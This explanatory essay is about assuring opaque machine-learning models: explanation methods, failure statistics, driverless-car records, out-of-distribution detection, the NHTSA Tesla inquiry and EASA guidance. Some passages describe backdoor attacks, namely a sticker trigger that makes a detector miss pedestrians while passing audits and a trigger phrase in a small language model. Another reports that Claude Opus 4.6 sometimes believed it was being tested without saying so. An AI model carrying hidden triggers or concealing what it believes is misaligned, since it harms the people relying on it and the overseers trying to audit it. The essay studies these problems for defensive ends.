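Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heat map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that describes the network's reasoning should change.

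Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that makes a coarse map from one of the network's later layers, passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals, gave almost the same map after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Its maps mostly traced the edges of objects, much as a simple edge detector does without using the network.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Some explanation methods still produced maps that outlined the object, similar to the maps for a network trained on the correct labels.

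If such a map outlines a pedestrian, a safety reviewer could easily conclude that the detector responds to people, when the outline comes from the photograph. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

The problem extends beyond heat maps. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal values down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.) The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using a standard analysis, they found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's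 emotions, because they had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

The same error is easy to make with a neural network. If engineers test 1,000 neurons for a response to violet ink, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 neurons will seem to respond even if none does.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and compare it with a meaningful alternative. For a melanoma detector, one alternative is the explanation from an untrained copy. A concept score of 0.8 for ink would be weak evidence that the detector relies on ink if untrained copies scored 0.75.

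### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the situation that matters most for assurance, where a model relies on a spurious signal that its users don't know about. They added artificial signals (a small text tag, a stripe or a blurred background) to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs, so that a signal went with a particular label. They trained models that demonstrably relied on these signals, and normal models for comparison, then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, tests for human concepts, and lists of the training images that had most influenced an output.

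A reviewer who knows about a signal such as the tag can pick images that contain it and check whether the explanation points to it, but one who does not will mostly look at ordinary images. The researchers therefore compared explanations of the faulty and normal models on images without the signal, to see whether anything would concern a reviewer. They also checked whether explanations of normal models raised false alarms on images with the signal.

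The methods were ineffective when the reviewer did not know which signal to look for, especially when that signal was the blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes highlighted a signal that the model did not use. A reviewer who relied on these methods could therefore approve a faulty model or reject a sound one.

Rare shortcuts are also hard to find because a reviewer's sample may not include them. If a tag appears in 1% of images and a reviewer examines heat maps for 50 images chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 contains the tag. The horse tag was much easier to find because it was in a fifth of the horse pictures.

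Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to solve this by having a computer group similar heat maps across the whole collection, so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. The groups for horses separated pictures that the older classifier recognised by the horse and rider, by the tag, or by wooden hurdles. Grouping also showed that the neural network, which had seemed sound, was using padding at the borders of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. The network needed square pictures, so software had padded them, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object. They confirmed the finding by padding the pictures differently.

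Grouping does not always work, as Delzer and Bender found when they tried to recover group labels from heat maps.

Some shortcuts have no location for a heat map to highlight. Bender and colleagues note that such maps can miss a network's sensitivity to an object's size or position or to an image's overall colours, and that they cannot highlight the absence of a feature. For example, if a network uses the absence of a chest tube as evidence that a lung is healthy, the X-ray contains no tube for the map to highlight.

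Altered images can reveal some of these cases. Bender and colleagues describe a network trained to recognise blond hair from pictures that included few blond men. An image generator changed pictures of blond women until the network no longer answered "blond", and sometimes the results were pictures of blond men. The hair was the same, so the network must have been using gender, which no single patch of the picture would have shown.

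An explanation may highlight a suspicious object without showing whether the model relied on it. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* includes heat maps for X-rays from Leeds that a network had correctly identified as showing COVID-19. The heat maps highlighted the lower lungs, where signs of the disease would be expected, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The researchers say only that the network may have used the wires, tubes and annotations as shortcuts. Removing the wires from the images and running the network again would directly test whether it relied on them.

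The table compares the image shortcuts by whether reviewers suspected them, where they were in the image and how researchers confirmed them.

| Shortcut | Did reviewers suspect it? | Visible place in the image? | Confirmation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow behind wolves | 12 of 27 did | Yes | Researchers planted it | 25 of 27 named it |
| Tag on horse pictures | No | Yes, in a fifth of them | Cut out and pasted in | Found by heat map |
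| Letters on COVID-19 X-rays | Data sources gave reason to | Yes | Swapped between images | Found by heat map and image generator |
| Padding around aeroplanes | No | Yes, at the borders | Changed the padding | Missed by eye, found by grouping |
| Wires on Leeds X-rays | Yes | Yes | None | Unresolved |
| Blurred background | No | No distinct object | Researchers planted it | Missed |

Reviewers who already suspect a shortcut know which images to examine, but the horse tag shows that they can find a shortcut without suspecting it first if it is common and stands out. For heat maps, it matters more that the shortcut has a visible place in the image, because heat maps can only highlight parts of an image. Reviewers can check a finding by removing the feature from the input. If the network ignores that feature, its output will stay the same, which shows that the finding was a false alarm.

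### Whether people notice the fault

Even an accurate explanation helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that added up either two or eight weighted features. Some saw the features' weights, and others saw only the model's prediction.

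Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. Some of the apartments were unusual, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, and the model priced these far too high. Participants who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

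Ghassemi cited this kind of result to argue against explanations in medicine. It comes from untrained people making quick estimates, so it is weak evidence about an engineer who spends a week auditing a model. It is more relevant to operators, who have to judge one output at a time.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) was a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some saw only a model's predictions, and others also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

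The researchers made some of the models systematically wrong. One reported that pneumonia was likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these models highlighted parts of the X-ray with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. Without a model, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their diagnoses.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
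|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

Heat maps reduced the harm from biased models by about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even a reduction of 7.2 points would leave much of the harm. The clinicians worked online from written cases, and specialists in reading X-rays might have done better.

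Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The students in the husky experiment had studied machine learning, and many suspected the background before they saw any explanation. This difference may partly explain why the results differed, though a patch of snow is also much easier to recognise as irrelevant than a patch of an X-ray.

### The argument for certifying explanations

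Despite these failures of explanations, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that performance tests alone can never be enough. Their theorem applies to any measure that developers can calculate from a model's test inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs, such as accuracy. Another such measure is coverage, which is how often a model that gives a set of possible answers includes the right one, and which might have a target of 90%.

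The proof constructs two models that behave identically in the test. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives image *x* a score *s*(*x*) and reports a person if the score is above 0. A compromised version calculates

*s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *W* × *v*,

where *v* is 1 if a certain sticker appears in the scene and 0 otherwise. If no test image contains the sticker, *v* is always 0 and the two detectors give exactly the same outputs. Every measure based on those outputs is then the same too. But if *W* is −100, the compromised detector will miss a pedestrian who wears the sticker.

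The detectors differ in how sensitive their scores are to *v*. This sensitivity is 0 for the original and −100 for the compromised version, even in a scene without a sticker, so an auditor who calculates it can tell them apart. The general theorem says that for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, two models exist that

- get identical results on every prediction-based measure in the test
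- differ by at least β in a score for how closely their sensitivities match a reference
- differ by at least γ in accuracy in use.

The proof is valid, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests because it relies on a feature that is absent from the test data. Shakhovska and colleagues present the two models as an example of what is possible and do not claim that real models usually contain such a feature. They also show that the result holds approximately if the feature varies slightly in the test data. To that extent, the theorem formalizes a familiar weakness of held-out tests.

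Nor does an explanation always reveal the difference. Suppose the compromised detector instead calculates

*s*″(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *W* × max(0, *v* − 0.5).

When *v* is 0, the score and its sensitivity to *v* are the same as in the original detector. A sticker still lowers the score by 50. An auditor who calculates sensitivities only on ordinary images would therefore approve this version. The problem is realistic because neural networks contain many functions of this shape.

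A tester could also catch either compromised detector without inspecting its internals, by putting stickers on pedestrians and checking whether the detector still finds them. The theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only tests on the original data, but the tester would have to think of trying stickers. The sticker test would work even when a supplier keeps the model's internals secret, a case for which Shakhovska and colleagues recommend audits at the supplier or by third parties with access.

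The paper's experiments show both the promise and the limits of the approach. In one, the researchers trained a simple linear model on messages from Telegram, a messaging service, to predict which ones people would forward most. They simulated an attacker who adds a rare cue to many of the heavily forwarded training messages, then to other messages the model sees in use. They compared the importance the model's explanation gave each feature with a reference pattern, and counted a difference of more than 0.20 as a failure.

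| Measure | No cue in training | Cue in 80% of heavily forwarded training messages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's messages misread as heavily forwarded | 28% | 88% |
| Accuracy on matching validation data | 73% | 89% |
| Coverage (target 90%) | 90% | 90% |
| Change in explanation (limit 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Accuracy rose because the cue made the task easier, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the model was improving. The explanation measure changed in the expected direction, and features from the cue made up half of the 20 that gained most importance. But 0.18 is below the paper's own limit, so the model would have passed. The model was also linear, so a reviewer could have read its weights directly. The experiment therefore supports using readable models at least as much as explaining opaque ones.

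The researchers repeated the attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a trigger phrase as the cue. The attack's success rate rose from 39% to almost 100%, while coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90%. The explanation audit also used clean messages and missed the trigger too, which Shakhovska and colleagues report as a limit of their method. Even without an attack, the language model's explanations varied so much between training runs that they stayed at or above the 0.20 limit, so the audit could not reliably pass a sound model either.

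Other results show that the two kinds of measure respond to different problems, so monitoring both gives developers more information than monitoring either one. With 300 training messages instead of 4,000, the change in explanation rose from 0.13 to 0.33, while coverage hardly moved. As the news changed between January and May, coverage fell from 93% to 82%, with little effect on the explanation measure.

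A changed explanation does not prove that a model is faulty, because models with the same outputs can weight their inputs very differently, as the example of the two speed sensors showed. A model can also be unsafe when its explanation is unchanged, because the measure depends on the reference pattern. If the reference model already relied on a hospital's metal token, a new model that did the same would pass.

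### Tools that put a language model's internal values into words

Some recent work, much of it on large language models, tries to find out what a model represents internally without starting from a list of suspected features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tool uses two copies of a language model. One turns a set of internal values into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from that description. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate.

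Training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so a description could help the second copy reconstruct the values and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

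They also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is encouraging because the investigator has to discover the fault instead of confirming a suspicion, as in the 2022 tests on images. But the results do not automatically carry over to a pedestrian detector, whose internal values may be harder to put into words.

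*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a change in the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had long aimed to understand language models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what a model writes.

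According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

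## Can testing and monitoring replace understanding?

Developers who cannot interpret a model directly or trust an explanation of it can still run the system and count its failures. How much they learn depends on how rare the failures must be.

### How long a failure-free test has to run

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*pT*). If testers see no failures and want confidence 1 − α that the true rate is at most *p*, this probability must be no higher than α, so they need

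*T* = −ln(α) / *p*.

Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence (α = 0.05, so −ln(α) is about 3), testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. If they saw one failure, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing would take too long to show that such software is reliable enough. A system that just met their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take over a century.

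Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should expect after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability of a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running another 10,000 without failure. It would need 99,000 failure-free hours to have a 99% chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure.

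Road deaths are frequent enough that the amount of testing needed is less extreme. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel before their safety could be compared with that of American drivers.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
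| Miles to show a rate no higher, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion.

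### What prior evidence adds

These calculations use only the test results. Engineers usually have other evidence about a system, such as hazard analysis, design reviews and proofs about parts of the code. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but the answer depends on a prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend such a distribution in full.

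Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for much less. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) later applied it to road tests of autonomous vehicles. In a simple version, the engineers state only that they have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. It places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*, the rate they want to rule out. After *T* hours without a failure, their confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

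θe^(−ε*T*) / [θe^(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pT*)].

Suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before any testing, that the failure rate is below one in 10 billion hours. They then need about 830 million failure-free hours, instead of 3 billion, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion hours. If they want to show that a car's fatality rate is below the current road death rate, and are already 90% confident that it is below a tenth of that rate, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to about 76 million.

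Even the reduced figure of 830 million hours is about 95,000 years. The saving also depends on strong prior confidence. If the engineers start at 50% instead of 90%, they need about 300 million miles, more than the simple calculation requires, because the method assumes the worst about the remaining 50%. For conventional code, much of the prior confidence comes from people who have read the design and checked it against its requirements. Reviewers cannot check a neural network's decision rule, so they have less basis for a figure like 90%.

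### Changed conditions and updated models

A clean safety record predicts future safety only if the system keeps operating in the same mix of conditions. For example, a fleet that has driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash has, with 95% confidence, a fatal crash rate below one per 100 million miles. But if only 0.1% of those miles were in fog, the 300,000 foggy miles show, at the same confidence level, only that the rate in fog is below one per 100,000 miles. If the fleet moves to a city where a tenth of all driving is in fog, its record no longer rules out a rate of one fatal crash per million miles, about 90 times the rate for human drivers.

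Engineers who could read the software might see whether fog affects it, and exactly where. With an opaque model they have to measure the effect of each condition, and they may not think to test conditions less obvious than fog, such as the colour of a scanner's images.

The second assumption is that a model's record still applies after the model is updated. Developers of an opaque model have little basis for assuming this, because they cannot tell which behaviours retraining has changed.

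If the record restarted with every update and a fleet covered 20 million miles between updates, developers could at best show that the current version's death rate was below one in 6.7 million miles. American drivers have about one death in 92 million miles. To use the old version's record, developers can argue that the new version is at least as safe. But if they are only 90% sure of this, that record alone cannot make them more than 90% sure that the new version is safe, however many miles the old one covered.

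### The record of driverless cars

The largest body of field evidence comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs them in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of all human drivers in the same areas, using police records and excluding freeways. It adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes and include crashes that were another driver's fault.

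| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury, in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The reduction in injuries is much too large to be due to chance. It varies by type of crash, from 97% for single-vehicle crashes to 48% for rear-end crashes. The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. That range doesn't account for any error in the human rate.

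The comparison has weaknesses, some of which matter little. People fail to report many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The human drivers also include drunk drivers and people driving old cars. Waymo cites a study conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent car models. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day.

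Waymo publishes these figures itself, but they come from crash reports that US law requires, and anyone can download the data. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own assessment and counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly 1.3 per million.

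Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. At the average American rate, its 271.3 million miles would involve about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that mileage would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours is even further out of reach. At 25 miles per hour, the fleet has driven for about 11 million hours, so a perfect record would show only that the rate is below one failure in 3.6 million hours.

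The data show the average performance of a whole service, including its sensors, its maps of where it may drive and the staff who advise cars remotely in confusing situations. They provide little evidence about any single version of the software, because Waymo pools all its releases and dividing the miles by release would leave too few for each. They also can't establish how the cars would do in snow, which is rare in all five areas, or on freeways, where the company has driven too little for a comparison.

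Waymo had none of these miles when it first sent out a car without a driver. It relies on a safety case to approve each release, then uses the road data to check that the process works. That seems right, because strong field results are good evidence for keeping a service running and for trusting the methods that approved it, but someone has to accept each version, including the first, on other grounds.

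### Two ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs unlike those in a system's training and tests, so that the system can slow down or stop whenever its track record no longer applies.

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A network produces a raw score *z*ₖ for each class *k* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

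Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed flagging an input when the network's highest class probability is low. With scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes, the highest probability is 94%. With scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, it is 51%, and a detector with a threshold of 70% would flag the input. The detector can miss an object that belongs to none of the classes the network knows, because the probabilities always add up to 100% over those classes. Such an object can still score 8, 2 and 0, which gives the first class a probability of 99.7%.

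A second kind of detector measures how far an input lies from the training data inside the network. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) take the values *h* in one of the later layers and calculate the Mahalanobis distance to each class:

*d*ₖ² = (*h* − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μₖ).

Here μₖ is the average of those values for class *k*, and Σ describes how they usually vary around the average. A deviation counts more in a direction where the training examples hardly vary. The detector flags the input if even the nearest class is too far away.

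Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many detectors in *OpenOOD v1.5*. One test used a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object and measured how well each detector separated familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. The score was the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | AUC, unfamiliar but similar objects | AUC, very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.76 | 0.85 |
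| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| ASH, which discards most late-layer values first | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Detectors work best on images that differ most from the training data, such as close-ups of textures. On objects similar to those in the training data, which are more likely to turn up on a road, the more elaborate ASH was hardly better than the simplest detector. The ranking of detectors also changes with the subject of the images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images in *OpenMIBOOD* and found that conclusions drawn from ordinary photographs did not carry over.

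False alarms limit these detectors too. If developers set the threshold so that it rejects 5% of familiar images, a camera that takes 30 frames a second will produce 1.5 false alarms a second. If one frame in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar and the detector catches 80% of those, only about one alarm in 630 will be real. Developers can make the system wait for several alarms in a row, but successive frames resemble each other, so false alarms cluster as well.

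### Why a detector can miss something new

More data or a better formula may not solve the problem, because the detector can use only what the network has learned to represent. The National Academies committee calls deep networks "lazy" in this sense. A classifier learns the features that separate its classes, and its training does not require it to learn any others.

Suppose a network has to tell lorries from motorcycles, and size alone is enough to do it. An overturned lorry is as large as an upright one, so the network gives both nearly the same internal values. The Mahalanobis distance is small, the probability of "lorry" is high, and neither detector raises an alarm. A person would notice that the wheels are in the wrong place, but the training task didn't require the network to record where the wheels are.

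Networks that learn from unlabelled images have a milder form of the same problem. They learn how their training images vary, so they can miss an object that differs in a way those images never did. The committee notes that current work trains on data as varied as possible, with no guarantee that they include every kind of variation that will matter. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this family of detectors has no simple fix, since a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture has features that distinguish the two.

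Detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on which features the network uses, and the model is hard to assure because engineers don't know what those features are. If they did, they could work out which unfamiliar inputs the network would miss.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a more modest approach that has the model give a set of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often the set includes the right one. The National Academies committee illustrates this with photographs of a fox squirrel. The set contains more animals when the photograph is harder to classify.

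Developers need a trained classifier and *n* labelled examples that they kept out of its training. For each example, they calculate

*s* = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct answer).

For 90% coverage, they sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the limit *q*. With 99 examples, *q* is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the set includes every class whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.85 and the model gives 60% to "pedestrian", 25% to "cyclist" and 10% to "signpost", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a car can act on that without choosing between them.

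The guarantee holds whether or not anyone knows how the model works. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it falls in the first 90 at least 90% of the time. An inaccurate model still meets the guarantee, but its sets are larger and less useful.

The guarantee covers only the average. A detector could include the right answer in 93% of day scenes and 33% of night scenes and still reach 90% overall if 95% of the scenes are day scenes. The guarantee also assumes that nothing has changed since the developers collected their examples. In the experiment with Telegram messages, coverage fell within months as the news changed. If an object belongs to none of the model's classes, no set can contain the right answer.

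The committee therefore wants developers to calibrate such measures on data from actual use. This is easy for some tasks. When a car predicts where another vehicle will go, it can check the prediction within seconds and correct its margins as it drives. But when a car fails to detect a pedestrian, it may never receive a label showing the error.

A system's ability to detect its own uncertainty is useful only if the system has a safe way to respond. The committee gives the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and approach, which may let it recognise the object. This works when the car detects that its perception is poor.

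### Tesla's warning of poor visibility

A current US investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which may have failed to detect when its cameras' view of the road was too poor. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates under a human driver's supervision, and relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. When Tesla began to stop using radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

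NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency now counts nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. Its table lists one death and one injury, while E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* gives two injuries.

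The alleged defect is that the degradation system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) fails to detect when the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has not found that a defect exists, but it says the available data "raise concerns". In the crashes it has reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA reports that in these crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

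Tesla started work on an update to the warning in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been using it. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The agency's next questions show how much evidence a monitor of this kind needs. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the size of the data sets behind two versions of the warning, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of correct and missed detections. These requests suggest that the warning is itself a trained classifier. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking made it miss more real hazards.

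NHTSA also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that FSD could not handle the situation or that they had to intervene. It also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including one by Elon Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

The documents illustrate a risk of containment, because a warning that depends on the same cameras as the driving software is probably least reliable when that software is most likely to fail. They do not show that a learned model caused any of the crashes, since glare can hide a vehicle from any camera, whatever software processes the image, and a driver who was watching the road might have braked.

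Nobody can calculate a failure rate from nine crashes without knowing how far the cars drove in conditions such as fog or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in those conditions. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to finish its answer about unnecessary braking. The investigation appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no recall announced. According to E&E News, if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel will consider whether the agency should force it to.

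## What regulators and standards accept

US carmakers certify their own cars, so NHTSA usually examines a system such as Full Self-Driving only after people have started using it. Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before their aircraft can carry passengers, so they have to agree with the regulator in advance on what evidence to provide for a learned model.

The documents that describe this evidence are not equally binding. A law or regulation binds everyone it covers. A standard binds a developer only if a law, regulator or contract requires it, although following one is often the easiest way to show that a product is safe. Guidance describes what a regulator expects, but applicants can propose other ways to comply. Several important documents are still drafts.

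None of the regimes described here requires an interpretable model. Most combine measured performance with some explanation and containment. They differ more in how much potential harm they accept from a learned model.

### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is guidance, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are binding requirements written for one product when existing rules do not fit it.

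EASA asks every applicant for a full analysis of safety, security and ethics. The remaining work depends on the system's integrity level and how much authority it has. A Level 1 system helps a person who makes and carries out the decisions. A Level 2 system can act by itself while a person oversees and can override it, and a Level 3 system has full authority. Authority and integrity level are separate, so a display that only advises a pilot can still be safety-critical.

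Learning assurance extends the conventional process, in which engineers trace code to requirements. It covers all the planned work done to build confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The model must meet its requirements, generalise to new data and be robust. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA draws its version as a W, made of two Vs. The first covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained model, and the second covers installing the model on its real hardware and verifying it again.

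Some of EASA's objectives are very hard to meet. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that applicants must show there are no safety gaps anywhere in the operational design domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each, but the number of boxes multiplies with every added parameter.

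Another objective, LM-04, is to provide a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. EASA acknowledges that the limits from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. The error bounds for domain shift have the same problem.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where developers can avoid the problem. The researchers used simplified relatives of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, for which a table already gives the right advice in every situation on a fixed grid. They trained networks to reproduce the table, ran them on every situation in it, and put those the networks got wrong into a smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses a network only if the situation is not there.

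| | Horizontal avoidance | Vertical avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Situations on the grid | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and smaller table | 5 MB | 234 MB |
| Size of a plain list of the right advice, at one byte each | 2 MB | 36 MB |

The combined system makes no errors on the grid, so nobody has to estimate how well it generalises from one grid point to another. When the aircraft's situation falls between grid points, the system rounds it to the nearest one, and the guarantee does not cover the effect of that rounding.

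The last row of the table, calculated from the grid sizes, shows that the demonstration does not yet save memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a lookup table of at least 4 GB for ACAS X, but that table covers many more situations. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 21 MB. The work is mainly useful as a method of certification, and only for tasks where the right answer to every input is already known, which is not the case for detecting pedestrians.

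### When nobody can open the black box

EASA wants applicants to open the "AI black box" as far as practicable, but accepts that this may not be far enough. Its last group of objectives, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains.

Under objective SRM-01, applicants judge whether the learning assurance and explanations are sufficient after doing all the other work. They also consider any experience of the system in service, its authority and how critical its function is. If the evidence falls short, SRM-02 requires them to add protection. EASA's main example is a monitor that checks the model's output in real time and switches to a traditional backup. Another is a switch that lets the user turn off a function whose errors are distracting. The safety assessment must also cover these measures, and may require them to be independent of the model.

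This is a restricted form of the containment approach, because a monitor can make up for incomplete learning assurance or explanation, but not for an incomplete safety or security assessment. A traditional backup, which EASA prefers, is also less likely than a second opaque model to rely on the same shortcuts as the first.

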